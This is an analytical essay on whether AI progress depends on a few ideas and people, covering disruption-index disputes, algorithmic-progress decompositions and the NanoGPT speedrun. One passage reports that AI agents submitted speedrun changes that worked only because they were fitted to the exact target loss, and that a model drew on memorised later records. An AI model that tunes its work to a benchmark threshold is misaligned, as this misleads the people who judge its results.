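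Much of this argument was about a different claim, that science as a whole has become less disruptive. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* defends that claim against the objection about missing references. The 2025 reply lists many other studies that find a decline, including one that analyzed 463,000 physics papers using a measure designed to resist changes in the length of reference lists. These studies support a decline over time, but they do not settle whether small teams' papers are more disruptive than large teams' papers from the same year.

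Petersen and colleagues found that larger teams were slightly more disruptive after controlling for the length of the reference list, citations and year. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reproduced this result and traced it to counting citations over only five years. (Lingfei Wu is also the first author of the original study.) When they counted citations over ten years or more, small teams were again more disruptive. They found the same reversal in 676,831 papers from 2005 when they compared five years of citations with twenty. They attribute it to small teams' work taking longer to gain recognition.

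If this is right, the index cannot yet say much about modern AI, since even the transformer paper is only nine years old.

### The 2026 dispute

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, re-examined the question using 47 million publications. They reproduced the original pattern, then randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were as short as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations over two years or thirty, which makes it harder to attribute the disagreement to the citation window alone. Because deleting references also changes which earlier papers count, Huang and Xie use this exercise to diagnose the index and do not claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive.

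They also proposed a new measure, 1D, which compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the scores. In the example with two references, the score is 0.4 against the original reference and 0.11 against the famous paper, so 1D is 0.26. The famous paper lowers the average but no longer dominates it. Across all papers, the average 1D rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

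Huang and Xie tested both measures on papers that experts had recognised as breakthroughs. They calculated how often a randomly chosen breakthrough scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper. For Nobel Prize papers, this happened 73% of the time with the standard index and 98% of the time with 1D. The Nobel papers also had larger teams, averaging 6.45 authors compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same broad fields and decades.

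Lin, Yang and Wu replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026). Their main example is a 1995 paper in which Davis and colleagues reported producing a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter, in sodium atoms. Another group had already done this with rubidium. The sodium paper earned a share of a Nobel Prize, but it extended the earlier discovery rather than replacing it. It scores −0.55 on the standard index, which seems reasonable, but +0.61 on 1D. Lin and colleagues found that 107 of 511 Nobel papers had negative scores on the standard index, and that 106 of these had positive scores on 1D.

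This is because a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself can never produce a negative 1D score. Suppose the paper in the earlier example also cited ten obscure references that no later paper cites. Each would score 1, so 1D would rise from 0.26 to 0.88, while the standard index would stay at −0.1. Large teams cite more papers, so if the extra references are mostly obscure, 1D will overstate how disruptive their work is. Huang and Xie define another version that gives well-cited references more weight, which should reduce the problem, but their main results use the unweighted one.

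The same arithmetic weakens the test on prize-winning papers. A paper with far more citations than its references gets a high 1D score almost regardless of how later researchers cite it. Nobel papers are usually heavily cited, so they may score high on 1D partly because they are famous. Larger teams also receive somewhat more citations on average, which alone could make 1D rise with team size.

Lin and colleagues' own evidence that large teams develop existing ideas is also incomplete. Among papers with the same number of references, they found that those by larger teams were more likely to score in the lowest 5% on the standard index, but this does not show that they were less likely to score in the highest 5%. Nobel papers are more likely than ordinary papers to score at either extreme, and the same could be true of papers by large teams.

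The two sides disagree about whether the standard index falls as reference lists lengthen. Huang and Xie find a steep fall up to about 30 references, whereas Lin and colleagues find no consistent trend among papers with the same team size. Lin and colleagues used a different sample, of 9.4 million journal articles, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Lin, Li and Wu had already argued in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (2025) that the index depends on how influential the most-cited reference is, not on the number of references. But this does not fully answer the objection, because a longer list gives a paper more chances to include a very influential reference, as in the example above.

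The correlation between team size and disruption changes direction depending on how researchers handle reference lists, so it is weak support for any claim about team size. The original finding may still be true, but it would be a mistake to cite it as established when arguing that AI progress comes from a few small groups.

### Computer science and AI

The evidence is weaker still for computer science. Wu and colleagues found the small-team advantage in about 90% of disciplines, but engineering and computing were among the consistent exceptions. They attribute these exceptions to their database, which covered journals but not conference papers. The data also include very few AI teams as large as the original transformer team, since fewer than 1% of the AI articles had more than six authors.

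Wu and colleagues did find the small-team advantage in software projects on GitHub. But they counted only a project's core members, meaning those who made more changes than its average contributor, and treated copying another project's code as a citation. Software projects measured this way are quite different from the work of designing and training a language model.

Huang and Xie's tests included two sets of celebrated computer science papers. For 38 papers connected with the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, the standard index ranked the celebrated paper above an ordinary one 79% of the time. For 276 papers that had won test-of-time awards, the figure was only 55%, barely better than guessing. The 1D measure reached 94% for both sets, though these papers are also likely to be highly cited. In computer science, the standard index does not closely match what award committees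 mean by lasting influence.

Huang and Xie report the relationship between team size and disruption for four broad domains, one of which combines computer science with physics, chemistry and engineering, so their results do not test the relationship in AI. A useful test of AI research would need conference papers, several years of citations, and a way to count people who contributed to a paper but are not on its author list.

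### Small teams inside large laboratories

Small teams may start ideas that large teams then scale up. Wu and colleagues found signs that large teams build on successful research by small teams. Muon, a method for adjusting a network's parameters during training, is one example in AI. Seven people introduced it in 2024, 28 authors scaled it up in a 2025 paper, and DeepSeek used it in V4.1-Flash in 2026.

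If this pattern is common, the field could have long author lists even if its ideas come from a few people. The hundreds of people credited on a model would mostly be turning a much smaller number of ideas into a working system. But the pattern would not show whether the same few people keep having the ideas, or how much of the final performance came from an idea rather than from scaling it.

The number of authors can be a poor guide to what a small team needed. DiffusionGemma's 20 core contributors could draw on the work of a company that had already built a family of models, so they did not have to assemble a computing cluster, write all their software or collect a new body of text from scratch. If the same 20 people had worked alone, they might have had the same ideas but been unable to test them.

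*Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), a policy paper that draws on Wu and colleagues, argues that small teams can begin new lines of research only if they have access to observing time. A paper with three authors may depend on a telescope that hundreds of people built and maintained. In AI, the equivalent of observing time is access to a large number of chips, and the people who allocate the chips may influence which ideas succeed as much as the people who propose the ideas.

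Shared resources may also change what small teams attempt. Wu and colleagues looked at papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from large government agencies. Small teams with this funding were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may be cautious, applicants may propose what they expect reviewers to like, or teams may feel bound by their submitted plans. A small group that has to persuade a company to give it thousands of chips could be under similar pressure. But a laboratory can let a team change direction in a week, which a government grant rarely allows.

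AI may make author counts even harder to interpret. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models a laboratory in which a leader supplies judgement while other people or AI systems carry out the work. Cheaper AI lets the laboratory take on more projects, which increases the need for people, but AI also takes over some of their tasks. Suppose people and AI could each do any task, AI cost a tenth as much as a person, and each 1% increase in the work carried out raised output by 0.6%. As AI took over more work, the team would grow until AI was doing about 93% of the tasks, then shrink.

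In a study of 36,186 preprints by 2,279 lead researchers, Fourie found no sign of either effect up to the end of 2025. He expected this because his survey evidence suggests that researchers only began using coding agents widely in late 2025. If AI adoption becomes nearly complete, his model predicts that teams in theoretical computer science will start to shrink around 2028. A single-author paper could then represent more work than a ten-author paper does now, with most of the work done by machines that aren't listed as authors.

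## Experiments that measure how much each algorithmic idea contributed

Experiments can measure an idea's compute-equivalent gain without relying on citations or author lists. A researcher trains one model with the idea and one without it, then compares how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. Researchers have done much of this work to explain one very large estimate of algorithmic progress.

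### The estimate from published models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text. They had enough information to use 231 of them. They started from a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that no model can avoid. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* adds the assumption that every parameter and every token becomes more effective by a fixed percentage each year. The percentages that best fit the data imply that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The paper's published version has a wider 90% interval of about 2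 to 22 months.

If that pace held from 2014 to 2023, better methods had the same effect as about a 22,000-fold increase in computation. The calculation starts in 2014, although later papers often give this number for 2012–2023. No comparison in the data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold, so the total is an extrapolation. It also includes improvements in data, because the formula cannot separate them from improvements in how models use data.

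This approach gives little information about individual ideas. Ho and colleagues did estimate the transformer's contribution separately, at a factor of 7.2, but the interval around that estimate runs from 3.3 to 45.7. On a log scale, the transformer's share of the 22,000-fold gain could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 38%.

### Why the estimate may be too high

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that the formula treats all laboratories as having equally good methods in any given year. If laboratories with better methods use less data because they need less to stay ahead, models trained on more data will tend to be built with worse methods. The estimated benefit of data will then be too small, and the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too high because too much of the fall in loss is attributed to better methods.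 If laboratories with better methods instead use more data, the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too low.

Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dataset sizes and dates. He set true progress in the use of data at 45% a year. The formula gave 93% a year when the correlation between the quality of methods and the size of datasets was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. These figures depend on his assumption about how much laboratories differ.

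His evidence that the estimate is actually too high comes from the exponent b, which measures how quickly more data lowers the loss. Controlled experiments found b to be about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by b, so he suggests their estimated rate might be nine times too high. Because the rate compounds, dividing it by nine would reduce the total from 22,000 to about 3.

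That seems too low, since the transformer alone gives a larger gain in most experiments. The two values of b are also hard to compare, because Ho and colleagues' preferred version omits E. Omitting E makes b smaller, but it can shrink the yearly term in the same proportion, which leaves the rate of progress about the same. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first-pass argument and says the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

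Ho accepts that the objection could be devastating to his estimate, but in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* he still guesses that the computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the factor at 16 to 60 a year for 2023–2025. Both estimates include post-training, so progress in pre-training methods could be much slower.

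### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency to individual ideas. In their ablations, they changed one component at a time in a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They tried several learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and recorded how much computation the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose that loss because it was the lowest that every version reached.

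| Component | Newer choice compared with older one | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Position of normalisation, which keeps signals in the network at a stable size | Before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Optimiser, which adjusts the parameters | AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67× |
| Encoding of word order | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| Activation function, applied inside the network's layers | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
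| Type of normalisation | RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Several common choices | under 1.05× |

None of these smaller improvements reaches a factor of 2, and their combined gain is less than the table implies. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer that reverted the activation function, normalisation, encoding of word order and learning-rate schedule to older choices. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the recurrent design that dominated language modelling before the transformer. The predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the smaller improvements.

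They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car may run worse than a Model T did, because its other parts were not designed for that engine. Reverting one component of a modern network may hurt its performance in a similar way, which makes the component look more valuable than it was when first introduced.

The size of the interaction depends on how the gains are measured. The combined gains of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across models of many sizes. Measured from individual training runs, they would be 2.7 and 5.9. The combined gain from the four reverted components would then be 2.7, only about a quarter below the predicted 3.55. Multiplying separate gains probably overstates progress, but perhaps by much less than the gap between 21.7 and 7.9 suggests.

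### Gains that grow with scale

A gain of 7.9 leaves nearly all of the 22,000 unexplained. Adding published estimates for the main omissions brings the total to only about 76. Gundlach and colleagues therefore asked whether some gains are larger for larger models.

They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. After subtracting an unavoidable loss of 1.9, they fitted a curve to the best results for each design:

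remaining loss = A × C^(−b)

Here C is training computation and b is the scaling exponent. A larger b means the loss falls faster as computation grows. They found that b was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the Retro version and 0.067 for the LSTM.

To reach the same loss as a transformer trained with computation C, an LSTM needs more computation by a factor proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Every tenfold increase in C multiplies this factor, the transformer's gain, by about 2.4. The gain was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. The fitted curves imply a gain of about 77 at the scale of training runs in 2017.

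This makes the transformer a scale-dependent innovation, meaning its compute-equivalent gain changes with the size of the training run. The Retro and modern transformers have similar exponents, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the later improvements as roughly constant factors. They treat the change of optimiser the same way.

Their 2017 figure is close to an experimental result by Hernandez and Brown, who found a 61-fold gain over an earlier design at translating English into French. (Gundlach and colleagues attribute a gain of 60 to Ho and colleagues, who cite that result but whose own estimate is 7.2.)

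### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

The other large gain came from a change in how developers use computation. The same amount of computation can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in computation to enlarge the model. A developer who followed their rule with ten times the computation would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 for the same tenfold increase. They demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla.

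Later studies traced Kaplan's error to experiments on small models, a parameter count that left some out, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. The mistake had little effect near the scale of the original experiments but a large effect on larger models.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain instead of measuring it. They assumed Hoffmann's formula for the loss is correct and worked out how much computation a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule. Their equation gives a gain of about 1.2 times at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and 18 times at 10²⁴ FLOP. The calculation also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, but for many models nobody outside the company that built them knows which rule it used.

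### The decomposition at 2023 scale

By 2023, a typical notable model used about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to this scale and multiplied the results.

| Change | Gain | Log share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% | Extrapolation from small training runs |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% | Calculation from published formulas |
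| All other improvements | 2.6× | 12% | Ablations and one estimate from the literature |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% | |

The last group includes an assumed gain of 2 from mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token. The activation function, normalisation, word-order encoding and learning-rate schedule therefore contribute a combined gain of only about 1.3.

The two large changes make up 88% of the total in logs. In the first version of the paper, their share was 91%. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the research group behind the paper, gives the 91% figure for 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the scale it uses for 2025. The difference is partly due to scale, because the two large gains grow with computation and the others are assumed not to. The group also revised its estimates between the versions.

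These results change what algorithmic progress means as well as how it is distributed. If developers had kept using the same two ideas and only bought more computation, a comparison of their models with an LSTM would still have shown rapid algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with numbers from the first version of the paper. The total gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold, but with computation held at 10¹⁸ FLOP it would have been only 155-fold, mostly from the transformer.

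The choice of baseline matters just as much. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, a developer trains increasingly large transformers that use mixture of experts. The efficiency gain grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. Measured efficiency can therefore rise steadily without a steady supply of new ideas.

### How much depends on the extrapolation

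The transformer's gain of 352 is based on a comparison at a scale where nobody trained an LSTM. Epoch AI notes that the first version extended its conclusions to 10²³ FLOP, although its experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ for transformers and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs. The current version extends them only to 1.3 × 10²², which is still about 13,000 times the compute of the largest transformer experiment. Either architecture's curve might bend between those scales.

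Small errors in the exponents have large effects over such a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25%, while keeping the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without keeping those results fixed, the gain ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, though that test also changes the losses they had observed.

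Each factor's share of the total, measured in logs, is more stable than the total itself. If the other two factors stay the same, the transformer's share is 63% with a total of 485 and 78% with a total of 35,860. The evidence that the gains are concentrated is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the LSTM was tested fairly. Gundlach and colleagues used a single one-layer design based on good practice from 2017. They tuned its learning rate and checked a two-layer version, which did worse at every size. But researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well, and there is very little work on scaling LSTMs. With similar effort, someone might have found settings that gave the LSTM a steeper curve, which would make the 352 smaller. The 352 could also be too low, because all the runs used sequences of only 128 tokens and transformers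 may have a larger advantage on longer texts.

The reconstruction also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the remainder could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, errors in the exponents, or many small innovations they did not test. If small innovations supplied all of the remainder, the transformer's log share would fall from 72% to 59%. Halving every eight months for the full 11 years from 2012 gives about 93,000, which would widen the gap to a factor of 28 and lower the transformer's share to 51%. But if Whitfill is right that the original estimate is too high, there may be no gap.

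Mixture of experts could account for part of the shortfall. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain from mixture of experts grows with scale, reaching 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. If the gain were 7-fold instead of 2-fold, it would exceed that of the Chinchilla correction, the shortfall would shrink from a factor of 6.5 to about 1.9, and progress would depend on three large ideas instead of two.

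The decomposition covers only part of what makes models better. Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training data, although *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that better data produced larger gains than better model recipes between 2019 and 2025. The decomposition also ends in 2023, before developers trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computation. They also leave out techniques that make training faster or more reliable without reducing the number of FLOP. A complete account could show that progress was less concentrated in a few ideas, or it could add a few more large ideas.

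### The comparison with Sanderson and colleagues

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed that some ideas, which they called compute-dependent, help mainly at large scale, and they called the rest compute-independent. Using figures from the original transformer paper, they estimated the transformer's gain at a factor of 20 to 50. The lower end comes from English-to-German translation, where the best earlier system used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and a transformer that did at least as well used 3.3 × 10¹⁸. (Sanderson and colleagues mislabel this comparison as English to French.) At both ends of the range, the earlier system combined several models, which makes the earlier approach appear to need more compute than it would with a single model.

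They also tested transformers with about 50 and 110 million parameters, much larger than those Gundlach and colleagues used. The next table shows the gain at each size.

| Improvement | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
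| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

FlashAttention runs the same calculation faster on a chip, so it should hardly change the number of FLOP. The methods in the last two rows reduce the computing resources needed to relate words to each other. Sanderson and colleagues expected these methods to help mainly at larger scales.

As in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, individual refinements are worth less than a factor of 2, but the results differ on how refinements interact. Here, multiplying the separate gains predicts a combined gain of 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger one, close to the measured 3.48 and 1.80. The two groups combined different components, so both results could be right, and it would be premature to apply the same discount for interactions to every set of improvements.

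The compute-independent gains also shrink as the model grows, which does not fit their name, though it is hard to know from only two sizes whether this is a trend. The larger model's figures also conflict with Sanderson and colleagues' own definition, under which both attention methods should have gains of at least 1 because they finished with a lower loss than the baseline. The experiments are a useful check on the size of small improvements, but they don't test the transformer's much larger gain, because Sanderson and colleagues did not train an LSTM.

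### Why a few ideas need not mean a few people

Even if the transformer accounts for about 70% of the progress in pre-training methods, the experiments don't show whether the same few people produced most of the large ideas. The two largest changes, the transformer and Chinchilla, came from different groups. The transformer paper's eight authors and the Chinchilla paper's 22 have nobody in common. But some people contributed to several ideas. Noam Shazeer, for example, worked on the transformer and on an influential 2017 version of mixture of experts, and he proposed SwiGLU.

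The largest share, 72%, also depends on what counts as one idea. Gundlach and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a complete transformer, which combined attention with older components such as layer normalisation and residual connections. They tested changes made after 2017 but did not test the original design's components separately. Some of the credit for the 72% may belong to the people who developed those components, and some of the gain may arise only when the components are combined.

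Credit is even harder to assign when an idea's benefit depends on scale. The transformer's gain over the LSTM more than doubles with each tenfold increase in computation, without further work by its inventors. Increasing computation requires people to raise money, build clusters and make larger training runs work, but the decomposition credits the whole gain to the transformer's design.

These experiments also compare the transformer with an LSTM that nobody improved after 2017. Without the transformer, researchers would have kept working on LSTMs and alternatives, so judging its counterfactual contribution requires a different baseline. Forethought argues that growing computation would also have made the transformer hard to miss, since by 2026 even a badly built one would easily beat an LSTM. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that such ideas can look modest in small experiments. A researcher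 who recognises one early, or has enough computation to test it at scale, could still bring it forward by years.

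## The NanoGPT speedrun as a record of individual contributions

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Nearly every record comes with its training time, its code and the names of the people who set it, so the records help show both how much an idea is worth and who supplied it. Ablations provide little information about who supplied an idea, and author lists don't measure what each person did.

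### How the competition works

Competitors use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model as quickly as possible to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. They can change the network, the optimiser and the software, but they all use the same text. The target comes from the researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. His reproduction took 45 minutes to reach that loss.

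The rules in Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues' *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024) require enough repeated runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target. Changes that affect only the engineering are exempt. As a result, records 22 to 25 probably miss the target very slightly, with a loss of 3.281. Keller Jordan, who runs the competition, let them stand because he thought his own change had caused the error.

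METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period the record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In a second study, METR counted 82 records by 38 contributors as of April 2026, with a 33-fold speedup.

### What each record added

Each record multiplies the speed, so log shares suit this competition. The table gives the ten largest shares of the 31-fold speedup, calculated from the times that Jordan and colleagues list.

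| Record | Minutes | Main change | Contributors | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.3 to 15.2 | Four changes to the network and its starting values | Grad62304977, Jordan | 11.1% |
| 2 | 45 to 31.4 | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | Jordan | 10.4% |
| 12 | 7.2 to 5.03 | A new software tool for attention, with longer sequences | KoszarskyB | 10.4% |
| 9 | 10.8 to 8.2 | Extra connections between layers, and two smaller changes | Grad62304977, Jordan | 8.0% |
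| 3 | 31.4 to 24.9 | The Muon optimiser | Jordan, Bernstein | 6.7% |
| 6 | 15.2 to 13.1 | Muon's extra work divided among the chips | Jordan | 4.3% |
| 4 | 24.9 to 22.3 | Improvements to Muon | Jordan, bozavlado | 3.2% |
| 15 | 4.41 to 3.95 | Further connections, faster code | leloykun, YouJiacheng | 3.2% |
| 8 | 12.0 to 10.8 | Separate parameters for reading and predicting tokens | Grad62304977, Jordan | 3.1% |
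| 7 | 13.1 to 12.0 | Newer version of the PyTorch software | Jordan | 2.5% |

The top five records account for 47% of the total and the top ten for 63%. Those ten are 13% of the 76 improvements, which exclude the first record because it is Karpathy's starting point. A Pareto distribution this concentrated would have a tail exponent of about 1.3, compared with about 2.3 for physicists' citations.

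But the Pareto comparison leaves out the timing. All ten of these records are among the first 15. The last 36 of the 77 together add only 14%, and METR reports that no record after the 19th cut the time by more than 8%. The large gains came early and the small ones followed, rather than large gains appearing occasionally among many small ones.

Records also don't match ideas one to one. Record 5 combined four changes, and the times alone don't show how much of its 11% came from each. Muon's share depends on which records are counted, since its first record accounts for 7% but the three that introduced and refined it (3, 4 and 6) account for 14%. No idea here could have had a share like the transformer's in the decomposition by Gundlach and colleagues, because everyone started from a transformer.

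### Who set the records

If the people who share a record get equal credit for it, Jordan accounts for about 35% of the total improvement, KoszarskyB for 13% and Grad62304977 for 11%. Together they account for about 60%, not counting anything they did after record 41. The equal split is arbitrary, however. Jordan's solo records make up 19% of the total, and all the records that name him make up 52%, so his real share could be almost anywhere between the two. METR finds a similar concentration overall, with the top 10 of 38 contributors accounting for 90% of the speedup.

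How much of the speedup a contributor accounts for depends heavily on when they joined. METR interviewed two contributors who had set 30% of the records but accounted for only 12% of the speedup. Jordan had the advantage of going first, and gained 10% from a single record by tuning the learning rate and adding rotary encoding, which was already a common technique. Any competent entrant could have made those changes, so his counterfactual contribution from that record is probably small.

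The history lists only who set each record, so it omits anyone who was a week behind with the same idea. This makes it hard to tell how much the field depended on any one contributor, but the dates give some indication. Nobody set a record between late January and late May 2025. Of the next 20 records, 19 came from people who had set none before, and by October they had cut the time by another 22%. The early leaders had either moved on or run out of ideas, but newcomers could continue without them. The newcomers' gains were much smaller than the early leaders', though, and they built on the early leaders' code.

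### Where the ideas came from

An analyst at METR used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help classify every record by origin and depth. "Imported" records applied a known technique directly, "adapted" ones modified existing work significantly, and "invented" ones introduced an idea that began in the speedrun. Imported ideas produced a 6.7x speedup, adapted ideas 3.0x and invented ideas 1.6x. These factors multiply to roughly the total speedup, so on a log scale they account for about 55%, 32% and 14% of it.

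Only one of the first 20 records came from a new invention, the Muon optimizer, compared with a third of the later records. Competitors spent the first months catching up with published research and then had to find new ideas to make further progress. Muon alone accounted for about half of the speedup from inventions, measured on a log scale.

METR rated the depth of changes on four levels. A shallow change might be a software upgrade or a new setting, a moderate one takes some expertise, and a deep one is new or comes from an unexpected field. The highest level, "breakthrough", is for new research that others have widely adopted. Shallow and moderate changes together drove about 21 of the 31-fold speedup. If the 21 is a factor like the others, deeper changes contributed only a factor of 1.5, and the log shares are 89% and 11% rather than two thirds and one third. KoszarskyB's record 12,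 which accounted for 10% of the total, mostly consisted of switching to an attention tool that PyTorch's developers had just released.

These results favour the view that progress comes from many modest improvements, but only if we also count the people who made the tools and published the techniques. The speedrun credits the person who introduced an idea to it, but not the researchers who developed it elsewhere, such as those behind rotary encoding. The work of developing such techniques might be very unequally distributed among researchers.

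### What another 1% costs

METR also estimated how much labour each improvement took. The two contributors it interviewed recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that added up to a 9.8% speedup, or about 14 hours for each 1%. For the other records, METR had a language model estimate the effort from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates for the six records were too low, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58. METR's final estimate was 16 hours per 1% speedup, or very roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

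The time spent per record varies widely. One contributor spent 5 hours on a 1.3% speedup, while a 0.3% speedup took 16 hours. Most of the time went into failed attempts. For record 58, a contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days, and one of them, a new form of attention, gave a 3.1% speedup. Both contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said ideas were the bottleneck.

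Before about record 19, each 1% speedup cost around $200. The cost then rose more than tenfold and stayed surprisingly flat while the training time halved. METR doubts that it would stay flat over a wider range. The early cost was low because other people had already done most of the research. According to the language model's estimates, a change invented for the speedrun takes about eight times as much work per 1% speedup as one imported from elsewhere.

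METR's total for the whole competition is about 1,650 hours, which is less than one person's working year. This is almost certainly too low, because METR leaves out the roughly 500 hours that one of the two contributors said he had also spent thinking and chatting about ideas. Adding this one person's hours would raise the total by 30%. The total also leaves out people who tried to set a record and failed, so it is better evidence about successful contributors than about what a typical extra researcher would add.

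### What AI agents have added

The official history credits AI agents with four of the first 77 records, each shared with a human. The first, by the company Hiverge, cut the time by about 1%, which is 0.3% of the total speedup on a log scale. Another agent, Station, found that one setting had no effect in the compiled code, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four as deep but noted that they look much like recent human records. Nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts failed or how closely people directed the agents.

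In its second study, METR ran the agents itself, starting six models from record 78 with 32 H100 chips and budgets of up to $10,000. It wanted to find each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people would achieve the same improvement for the same money. Below that budget, the agent achieves more than people would for the same money. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which gave horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. The apparent progress of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The horizons depend heavily on how much it costs people to achieve a given improvement. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120.

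METR then asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the changes as if the agents had submitted them. He would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data. He rejected changes that worked only because the agent had fitted them to the exact target loss, and described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs".

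Agents have done better on a separate track that counts training steps instead of minutes and allows changes mainly to the optimiser and its settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990, after two agents had made about 10,000 runs between them. The agents built heavily on methods that people had recently posted. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

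Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models without internet access in August 2026. By then a contributor had claimed a record of 2,600 steps. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, went from 3,290 steps to 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap to that record. None of the agents produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all found the same useful ideas, but the models had learned from much the same literature, so this is poor evidence that people working independently would converge on the same ideas. The stronger agents repeated borderline experiments, kept small gains that weaker ones threw away, and went back to failed ideas once the rest of the recipe had changed. If human researchers differ in the same way, a list of ideas will miss much of what makes some of them better.

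AI agents in 2025 struggled to reproduce even known improvements. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned the speedrun's history into 19 tasks in which an agent had to reproduce the next record, sometimes with hints. Across 6,840 runs, even the best agents recovered less than half of the human speedup. Newer models may do better partly from memory. When METR started Claude Opus 4.7 from record 12, the model wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named some from later records.

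### Order and scale

A change's log share depends on when it was made. Removing one minute of fixed overhead would have shortened the original 45-minute run by 2%, but it would shorten a three-minute run by a third. The code is public, so somebody could rerun the changes in different orders and average the shares. The shares given here, like METR's, are based on the order in which people happened to find the changes.

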